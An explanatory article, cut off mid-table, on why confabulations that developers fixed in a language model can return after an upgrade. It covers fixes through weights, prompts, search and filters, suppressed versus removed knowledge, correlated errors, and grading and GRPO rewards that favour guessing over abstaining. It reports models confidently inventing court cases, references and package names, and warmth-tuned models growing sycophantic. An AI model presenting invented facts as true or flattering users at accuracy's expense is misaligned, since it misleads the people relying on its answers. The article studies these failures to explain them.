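# Why fixed confabulations can come back when a language model is upgraded

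## What it means for a fixed confabulation to come back

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text should come next. A confabulation is a false statement that the model makes up and presents as fact. (Researchers more often write "hallucination", which covers a wider and less clearly defined set of errors.) Developers and users notice particular confabulations and fix them. A fixed confabulation comes back when a newer version of the model gives the same false answer again, which can happen even if the newer version scores higher on most tests.

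### From training text to an answer

Given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. The model never looks up a fact during this process, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, gives this as the reason a fluent, confident answer can still be wrong. Many products add a search step that fetches documents and adds them to the question, but the model still writes its answer by prediction.

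Training determines the probabilities in two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the predictions fit the text better. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge, along with errors from its sources, but nothing about events after a fixed date called the knowledge cutoff. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further so that the model follows instructions and gives useful answers. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more probable.

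Pretraining produces confabulations even when the training text contains no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives this by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that can do the first can also do the second, because the probability it assigns to a statement can be used to classify the statement as valid or invalid. The rate at which it writes errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges statements. Models misjudge few spellings because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds that models rarely miss country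 capitals, which appear many times in the training text. Most court decisions are presumably closer to birthdays than to capitals, since few texts mention any given decision, while the format of a case name is easy to learn.

Post-training should remove such errors, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate*, its explainer of this work, that post-training does so only in part. The explainer also says that confabulation is not inevitable, because a model can always abstain by answering that it does not know.

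A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The steps are ordinary predicted text, and the model uses each one to predict what comes next. This helps a great deal with problems that can be worked out, such as a sum, but it may not help when the model lacks a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves, for the idealised case in which every candidate answer is equally likely, that computation alone cannot raise accuracy above a limit set by the information the model already has.

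An upgrade replaces the model behind a product or program with a newer version. The name and chat window may stay the same while nearly everything else changes. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) lists the random seed and other training settings, size, architecture and pretraining procedure as things that can differ between an old and a new language model. The list comes from work on small text classifiers, but it also applies to modern chatbots, where the post-training data and the instructions and filters around the model can change too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces false answers to pretraining, post-training and the process of answering, and an upgrade can alter any of these.

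### Made up, or merely mistaken

A model confabulates when it makes up plausible details that have no source, as when it cites a nonexistent court decision with a realistic name, year and court. Some false answers are ordinary mistakes instead, such as a slip in a long multiplication or a popular misconception that the model repeats because it appears on thousands of web pages.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulations more narrowly, as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model makes consistently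 because it learned them from bad data.

If a confabulation's false content is arbitrary, as that narrower sense implies, a later version of the model often won't repeat it. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also asked three companies' chatbots for the title of his dissertation and got three different wrong titles. A model choosing evenly among the 364 wrong dates would match an earlier wrong date about once in 364 tries, so an exact repeat on this kind of question suggests that something makes one false answer much more probable than the rest. Repeats are less informative when a question has few plausible wrong answers. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model returned "2" or "3" in ten trials, so two versions that both get that question wrong will quite likely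 agree by chance.

When discussing upgrades, it is more useful to define a confabulation broadly, as a false statement that the model makes up and presents as fact, whether or not it varies from try to try. The confabulations that come back are likely to be among those that vary less.

### Three outcomes and the rates built on them

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain. C, W and A are the numbers of questions with each outcome, and N is their total.

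- Accuracy is C / N.
- The error rate is W / N.
- A third rate leaves the correct answers out of the count. It is W / (W + A), the share of questions not answered correctly that received a false answer instead of an abstention.

The term "hallucination rate" is used for more than one of these. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses it for W / N, while *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the third rate. *AA-Omniscience* is a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 difficult questions that each model gets without search. Models are told beforehand that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The benchmark also has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough, and these are counted with the abstentions in the denominator.

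Accuracy and the third rate can rise together, as the counts below show. Jackson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) gives the later GPT-5.5's results on the same benchmark. The counts of wrong and remaining answers are calculated from the two published rates.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5 (high) | GPT-5.5 |
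|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39 | 57 |
| Wrong | about 49 | about 37 |
| Abstained or partially correct | about 12 | about 6 |
| Accuracy | 39% | 57% |
| Error rate (wrong / all) | about 49% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong / not correct) | 81% | 86% |

GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly and fewer wrongly, but when it didn't get a question right, it was slightly more likely than the older model to have given a false answer instead of abstaining. The comparison is rough because the reasoning settings may differ, and it skips the versions in between. The Decoder reports a modest improvement in the hallucination rate over GPT-5.4, the direct predecessor. If someone fixed a confabulation by getting the model to abstain, that question belongs in the third row, which has halved. Some of the questions in that row may have moved to "correct" and some to "wrong", but the totals don't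 show which.

A model that never abstains and never gives a partial answer scores 100% on the third rate, however much it knows, because every question it misses gets a false answer. So the rate measures how a model handles questions it can't answer correctly, but not how many of those there are. For example, in *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave acceptable descriptions of 38.80% of the things they were asked about. Llama gave false descriptions of 30.00% of all items and Gemma of 58.67%, and the whole difference came from how often each abstained.

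Nor do newer models always do badly here. In October 2026, on a revised question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with a hallucination rate of 4%. (The revision dropped questions that had become too easy, so this figure does not belong beside those in the table.)

### The same false answer, three versions apart

In this invented example, a lawyer asks a model for a court decision holding that a carrier who delivers late must refund the whole fee. Version A names *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping*, with a year and a court, but no such case exists. The developer learns of the error, and version B answers the same request with "I know of no such decision." Version C, a reasoning model, writes at length about the duties of carriers, how courts have treated late delivery, and what a leading case on the matter would have to decide, then names *Tarrow v. Quillby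 Shipping* again.

A fixed confabulation comes back, or recurs, when it appears again after an upgrade with the same false content. Establishing a recurrence takes three observations: version A gives the false answer, version B does not, and version C gives it again. Version B need not be a new model, because the fix may be in the weights, the prompt, the search step or a filter on the output. The fix can also be unintentional. If version B abstains on this question only because it abstains more often in general, the confabulation still counts as fixed and can come back later.

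"The same false content" means the same in meaning, since a model rarely repeats itself word for word. Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together if each implies the other, and that test works well here. Applying it still takes judgement. It put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups as launch dates for a television service, although either answer would have been good enough for most purposes. For court decisions, the names of the parties are a sensible criterion because a lawyer would search by them. By that criterion, *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping* with a different year is still the old confabulation.

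The behaviours of versions A and B are both common among models in use. Farquhar and colleagues list fabricated legal precedents among the known problems of language models, and a test from biology has the same structure as the lawyer's question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes how researchers gave 57 models 200 made-up species names to classify, explicitly allowing "NA" for unknown species. The models classified the non-existent species in 33.6% of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%. gpt-5-nano did best, ahead of the larger gpt-5. The test measured each model only once, so it cannot show whether any model moves from one behaviour to the other and back.

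### What resembles a recurrence

The concept most similar to a returning confabulation is the negative flip, a question that the old version answers correctly and the new version answers wrongly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers. A negative flip involves only two versions and any wrong answer, so the new error may be one that no earlier version made. Negative flips can occur even between models that differ only in their random starting weights. Yan and colleagues compared two such networks, which shared their architecture and training data. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images.

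Some recurrences are not negative flips. Suppose a real decision on late delivery exists but version B had not learned it. B's abstention was honest but not correct, so the upgrade to C replaces one incorrect outcome with another. A count of negative flips would exclude this change, even though the lawyer is worse off with an invented case than with none.

Version C might instead have named *Osgrove v. Lennick Carriers*, another non-existent case. That would be a new confabulation on the same question. It would be just as bad for the lawyer as a recurrence, and would have partly the same cause, because in both cases the model has stopped abstaining where it should. But it would give no reason to think that the old falsehood survived inside the model, and a filter that blocks the old name would catch the recurrence but miss the new name.

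A confabulation can also seem to come back when it was never fixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms and entities that do not exist. The models wrongly went along with them 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. A developer who asks version B whether *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping* is a real case may therefore get a firm no, even though the lawyer's original request still produces the name. Testing too few times can also hide the problem. If version A gives the false name in three tries out of ten and version B is no different, a single test of B will miss it 70% of the time, and five tests will all miss it about 17% of the time. When version C then gives the name, the error has not returned, because version B could still produce it.

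Finally, a correct answer can become false because the facts change. Suppose version A correctly cites a real decision as good law, and a higher court overturns it the following year. A later version whose knowledge cutoff falls before the reversal will cite the decision in the same words and be wrong. The model has not made anything up, so the remedy is newer information, through retraining or search. Anyone who tests new versions on old questions has to check that the reference answers are still true.

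## Why a fix may not carry over to a new model

In the lawyer's example, version B stopped naming *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping* because something changed after version A. The fix could be a change to the post-training examples, a direct edit of the weights, an instruction in the prompt, a search step, or a filter on the output. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that any such fix covers particular types of failure within a deployment whose tasks, users, document sources, rules and standards for an acceptable answer are stable. If one of these changes enough, other failures become possible. Their list does not include the model itself, but replacing the model presumably matters at least as much as replacing the document sources.

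### Five places for a fix

Suppose the developer trained version B on examples in which a model abstains on the lawyer's question, or on many questions like it. This changed version B's weights to make abstaining more probable. If version C has a new base model, it doesn't inherit that change, and the developer has to train it on the examples again. Even then the examples may work less well, because the developer wrote them to correct version A's errors and the rest of version C's post-training may make abstaining less probable, for instance by rewarding correct final answers but not abstaining. The confabulation returns if the invented name is still a probable continuation in version C and abstaining no longer is.

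A direct edit changes selected weights to alter how a model answers one kind of question, such as which software packages to use. Programmers install these packages of ready-made code by name from public registries, and language models sometimes recommend ones that do not exist. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B, asked for Python packages to work with a weather centre's tools, recommended both real and invented ones. The proposed edit aims to sharpen the model's distinction between real and invented names, rather than replace one bad recommendation with a fixed answer. But a new model has different weights, and often a different number of them, so the developer can't copy the edit across and has to make it again, which won't happen if nobody remembers it.

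An instruction such as "cite a decision only if you are sure it exists" stays the same after an upgrade unless someone rewrites it, but its effect may change. Models differ greatly in how closely they follow the same instruction, as the test with made-up species names showed. A developer who adjusted the wording until version B behaved well cannot assume that it will work with version C.

A search step fixes a confabulation when it finds the right documents and the model's answer is based on them. An upgrade may change when the model searches, what it searches for and how it reads the results. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2 Instant, to find a scholarly reference that does not exist. The model described the paper as real and pointed to a web page that had cited it. The paid version, GPT-5.2 with thinking,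 sometimes identified the reference as fake, depending on the prompt. So two models with access to the same web can give different answers about whether an invented source exists.

Tay describes a design, used in some academic search tools, in which the model writes only the identifier of a retrieved document, and ordinary software checks the identifier and inserts the full citation. An upgrade should do little harm to these citations, because the model never writes a title or an author's name. The model can still misreport what the document contains.

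A filter is separate software that inspects the output, so an upgrade doesn't change it, but it fails when the new model words the same error differently. A filter that blocks the exact string "Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping" will miss "the Tarrow decision" or "Tarrow versus Quillby Shipping Ltd" in version C's output. A filter can instead check names against a list of things that exist, and *PackMonitor* (2026) does something similar for package names while the model is still generating its answer. This kind of filter depends on the list rather than on the wording of the old error. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tracked 2,282 package names that models had invented and found that someone had registered 25 of them within about six months, at least one with malware. A filter that accepts every registered name would now let those 25 through.

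### Removing a false answer and suppressing it

Post-training and direct edits both change the weights. The change may remove the information that produced a false answer, or it may only suppress the answer, leaving the information in place but making the model less likely to express it. Version B abstains on the lawyer's question in either case, so its abstention doesn't show which happened.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained models on an artificial language in which every symbol can expand into any of several interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols. In one version, each symbol had six possible pairs. They then fine-tuned the models, continuing the training on narrower text that contained only three of the six. The share of the three omitted pairs in the models' output soon fell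 from one half to nearly zero.

The models had changed little internally. Luo and colleagues compared a model's internal state on a sequence with its state on the same sequence with a deleted expansion swapped in. The two states stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that time, the model had almost stopped writing deleted expansions, but it could still use those in the preceding text to predict what came next.

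Suppression follows a consistent signal in the new data, so the time it takes is proportional to 1/η, where the learning rate η sets the size of each weight adjustment. The internal representations decay through random noise in the adjustments, which partly cancels itself out, so their decay takes time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppression but quadruples the time until the underlying information decays. This lengthens the period in which the model no longer gives an answer that it could still produce. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a model that they trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one, but they did not test individual facts or confabulations.

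Work on machine unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular content, is closer to this case. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) changed only the prompt, emphasising key words connected with the supposedly forgotten knowledge. This recovered about twice as much of that knowledge as random sampling did. Version B might similarly abstain on the lawyer's exact request but still name *Tarrow* when a colleague words the request differently.

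Later training can also bring suppressed answers back. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites three studies in which fine-tuning a language model restored forgotten answers, even though the training data contained none of them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that sentences in the same format as the forgotten text restored the answers even when they were about other people or things, but text about the same people or things in a different format did not. Earlier work found that text on related topics could restore answers, so the cause is not settled. If format is the cause, fine-tuning version B on well-formed citations of real cases might revive the invented one.

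However, a returning answer does not prove that the old one was still stored. *When Forgotten Facts Return* tested this on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, by comparing a model that had been made to unlearn facts with one retrained without them. After the same further training, the retrained model also recovered forgotten facts, presumably by working them out from related data. A model may likewise be able to rebuild a confabulation from everything else it has learned, in which case even complete removal would not prevent its return.

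None of these studies followed a confabulation through a commercial upgrade, and most unlearning research targets true information. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of why unlearned content re-emerges, but it covers knowledge the model learned in fine-tuning, and many confabulations start in pretraining. The unlearning findings therefore probably apply only partly to confabulations, and only when version C is trained starting from version B's weights.

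### Why the new model has the same false answer available

If the developer pretrains version C from scratch, it inherits no suppressed answer that could return. A repeated falsehood must come from the training text or from the way models generalise from it. Successive models learn from much the same text, including its popular misconceptions and naming habits.

Different models make the same errors far more often than chance would produce. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, against 12.7% by chance.

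An upgraded model usually comes from the same company as the old one and is more accurate, and both make agreement more likely. Models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points more often on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and, where they had the data, for architecture and size. Agreement was very high between some related models. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B, which adds image input to a related language model, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the Helm questions that both missed.

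Multiple-choice tests overstate how often models would make the same mistakes on open questions, because they offer every model the same few wrong answers, some more plausible than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one of those questions, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did. A faulty answer key would also produce that pattern. Open questions allow more varied errors, such as the three titles that chatbots invented for Kalai's dissertation.

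Similar kinds of error are also weaker evidence than identical errors. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) sorted the mathematical mistakes of small and large Qwen and Llama models into types, and found similar relative frequencies at every size. A larger model may therefore make the same types of mistake as a smaller one without repeating any particular wrong answer.

Package names are a better test because a model can invent any name. Churilov gave the same programming questions to five models released by four companies between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the recommended package names against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. Most of the 2,282 distinct invented names came from only one or a few models. The 104 names that all five models invented make up less than 5% of the distinct names but about 42% of all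 invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363 across the five models).

More than half of the 104 names are one character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that tutorials and documentation may refer to a package by an informal name that differs from the one needed to install it, and that models may extend a naming convention to cases where it does not apply. Both would affect any model trained on public text, and one company's post-training would not remove the source of the error. Each model received each question only once, so the study shows names recurring across questions and models but does not test whether they recur when the same question is repeated.

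*WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Of the 325 distinct JavaScript packages that newer models used in code from real chat logs, 21 were invented, and each of those appeared only once. Repeats would be rare anyway with so few packages and users asking about different things, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every invented name has a counterpart in the next model.

### Invented references in published papers

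Confabulations can also enter the text that later models learn from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They looked up each title in two large scholarly databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic references and fix badly extracted titles, repeated the lookup, and searched Google Scholar for whatever remained.

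Some real references fail such a check because of formatting errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the rate of unmatched references from before the spread of language models as a baseline and attributed the later excess to the models, without labelling individual references as invented. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued through December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The estimate covers only references with non-existent titles, and the attribution is based on timing and on the higher rates in papers whose wording suggests use of a language model.

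Review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. When invented references named real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the ones named in comparable real references. If a model draws on the same prominent names each time, it has fewer possible inventions, which probably makes repeats more likely.

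Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, since developers often train models on these same open collections, but they did not measure whether any model repeats an invented reference because it was in the training text. Tay doubts that this happens, arguing that each such error is too small a fraction of the training data to influence the output reliably. This fits the earlier point about birthdays that appear only once. Some invented references appear more often, though. The one Tay asked ChatGPT about had 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so people may have invented it. Nobody seems to have tested how many times an invented reference must appear in the training text before a model repeats it.

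The false answer can also return more directly through search, which needs no training. If an article cites *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping*, version C may find the article, take the citation as evidence that the case exists, and give the lawyer the old false answer with a link.

### What else an upgrade changes

A false answer can return without any change in how the model reasons. One possible cause is a change in the decoding method, the rule by which the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared several methods on the same models, without changing their weights. Under the default method, 24.7% of the recommended Python packages did not exist. Always picking the most probable token lowered this to 19.3%, while another method, DoLa, raised it to 32.3%.

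It is easy to wrongly credit or blame reasoning for a difference between models. Churilov found that Claude Haiku 4.5 invented packages less often than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at first attributed this partly to Haiku's extended thinking. He withdrew that explanation when he discovered that his program had not turned on extended thinking for either model. Differences in post-training may be responsible, but he could not test that.

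Training a model to change its tone can also affect its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. For the training data, they instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 model responses in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then compared each original model with its warm version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, medical questions and conspiracy theories.

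The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average.

| Task | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The gap widened in some conversations, reaching 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the work, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label it a hoax, but a warmer one may treat it as plausible. Although the myth is a popular misconception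 rather than a confabulation, the example shows how a correction can weaken when a developer changes something apparently unrelated.

To check whether any fine-tuning would do the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but their error rates were still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. Asking for warmth in the prompt, without any training, had smaller and less consistent effects.

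Commercial post-training is more elaborate than the training in this experiment, which measured errors in general, not the return of particular ones. On the standard tests MMLU (broad knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only those scores before an upgrade would have had little reason to hold back the other four models.

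## How training for better reasoning can weaken abstention

Version B in the lawyer's example abstains, which is the best a model can do if it would otherwise invent a case. But the graders that developers use in training and testing often give an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. If developers train and select version C with such graders, it may stop abstaining, even though nobody meant to undo the fix.

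### When a guess scores better than an abstention

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts c points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)c points from answering. This is more than 0 when

p > c / (1 + c)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering scores better only when the model is more than 75% sure.

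Without a penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero. A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. The proof assumes that the grader would accept some answer other than an abstention, so at least one candidate has a positive probability of being right and an expected score above zero.

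Several national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers to discourage guessing, but most tests of language models don't penalise them.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that confabulations persist through post-training largely because developers compare models on tests with a threshold of zero. They examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention might get 3 or 4 for failing to help the user, while a fair reply containing made-up facts could get 5 or 6. Language models also grade several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which slightly raises the expected score for guessing.

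Kalai and colleagues' main example uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In 2025 they compared OpenAI's o4-mini with a newer small model, GPT-5-thinking-mini. For the 2026 version of their work, they ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini again, first with the questions alone and then with an added statement that wrong answers carried no penalty, so the model should make its best guess.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
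|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, 2026 run | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026 run | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The older model has higher accuracy on the plain questions, although it gives about three times as many false answers. In the 2026 run, a penalty of 0.09 points per wrong answer would rank the newer model higher.

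The last row is the most relevant to a fix that works through abstention. When prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and judging by the net changes, about nine in ten of its former abstentions became wrong answers. So the model could already produce a false answer to most of the questions it had abstained on. If a prompt can bring out those answers, training that favours answering presumably can too.

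A second experiment suggests how a developer might discard such a fix. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether their two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results without and with this check, with the wrong and abstained shares calculated from the published scores.

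| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check cut wrong answers by a third to two thirds, but it lowered accuracy for every model. A developer who ranked candidates by accuracy would therefore drop the check. When each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, the check raised all four models' scores.

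There are good objections to this account. A benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, and OpenAI accepts in its explainer that evaluations do not directly cause confabulations. Kalai and colleagues say that scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. That is plausible, but their experiments show only how scoring rules rank finished models, not how much those rankings influence developers. They also acknowledge that confabulation rates have fallen substantially since the early models, while most benchmarks were rewarding guesses. Developers evidently care about things other than benchmark scores as well. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it is less accurate than its predecessor on SimpleQA.

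Better scoring also can't help much if a model misjudges its own chance of being right. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the prompt, the four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Reinforcement learning may be partly responsible for this misjudgment. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched its success rate, but they matched it less closely afterwards.

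Finally, the lawyer will not tell the model how many points it loses for citing a fictitious case. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use. They also concede that classing answers as right, wrong or abstained is crude, since an answer can also be hedged or leave out doubtful details.

### How outcome reward treats an abstention

Benchmarks affect a model only through its developer's decisions, but an outcome reward changes the weights directly. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) describes how this works in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method used to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1.

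The model writes several attempts at the same question, each with reasoning and a final answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. It then computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

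Suppose one of eight attempts is right, five are wrong and two abstain. The table shows each attempt's score under an outcome reward and under a reward that deducts a point for a wrong answer.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1 of 8) | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +2.12 |
| Wrong (5 of 8) | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Abstained (2 of 8) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |

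Under the outcome reward, training discourages the abstentions as much as the wrong answers and encourages only the guess that happened to be right. With the penalty, training makes abstaining more probable whenever the share of right answers among the attempts that answer is below the answer threshold. Here that share is one in six and the threshold is 50%, so abstaining becomes more probable.

On a question about a decision the model has never learned, all eight attempts would fail and get the same reward, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Outcome reward therefore probably weakens abstention on the lawyer's question indirectly. The model learns to answer when guessing sometimes works, and the habit carries over to questions like the lawyer's, where every guess fails.

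Li and Ng prove a related result for a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question. Its reward is always zero, so the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, is also zero. In practice a model may occasionally respond differently, but outcome reward is poorly suited to removing a confabulation that appears on almost every try. As noted earlier, the less variable confabulations are also the most likely to come back.

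Li and Ng's other two theoretical arguments are less convincing. The first is that when right answers are rare, most attempts contribute nothing and an occasional success causes a large update. If 1% of attempts succeed, the standard deviation of the update is about ten times its average. This makes training unstable, but it's unclear why instability should favour false answers over abstentions. The second is that a model must keep its output varied to find the right answers, and that this variety raises the risk of made-up content. However, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which basic reinforcement learning made output less varied. This narrowing may be the greater worry for the return of fixed confabulations, since a model that produces fewer different answers is more likely to repeat a false one.

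### Why false steps go unpunished

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it does not distinguish true steps from false ones. Suppose a training question describes a contract that promises a full refund for late delivery and asks whether the carrier must pay, and the right answer is "yes". An attempt that cites an invented case, *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping*, and concludes "yes" gets the full reward, and the update makes the invented name more probable along with the rest of the text. An attempt that reads the contract correctly but mistakenly concludes "no" gets no reward, and the update makes its true sentences less probable.

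This matters little when false steps usually lead to false answers, because the reward then penalizes those steps on average. False steps often do lead to false answers in mathematics, but a yes-or-no question is a much weaker check, since about half of all unsound arguments could reach the right answer by luck.

### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

Li and Ng used three tests to compare six pairs of models, each made up of an ordinary model and a reasoning model. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many about common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. In both, a language model judged whether the answers were truthful. The third, the question-answering part of HaluEval, has 10,000 questions, and for each one the model must pick the factually correct answer from two candidates. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs,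 and for two OpenAI models that Li and Ng tested separately.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

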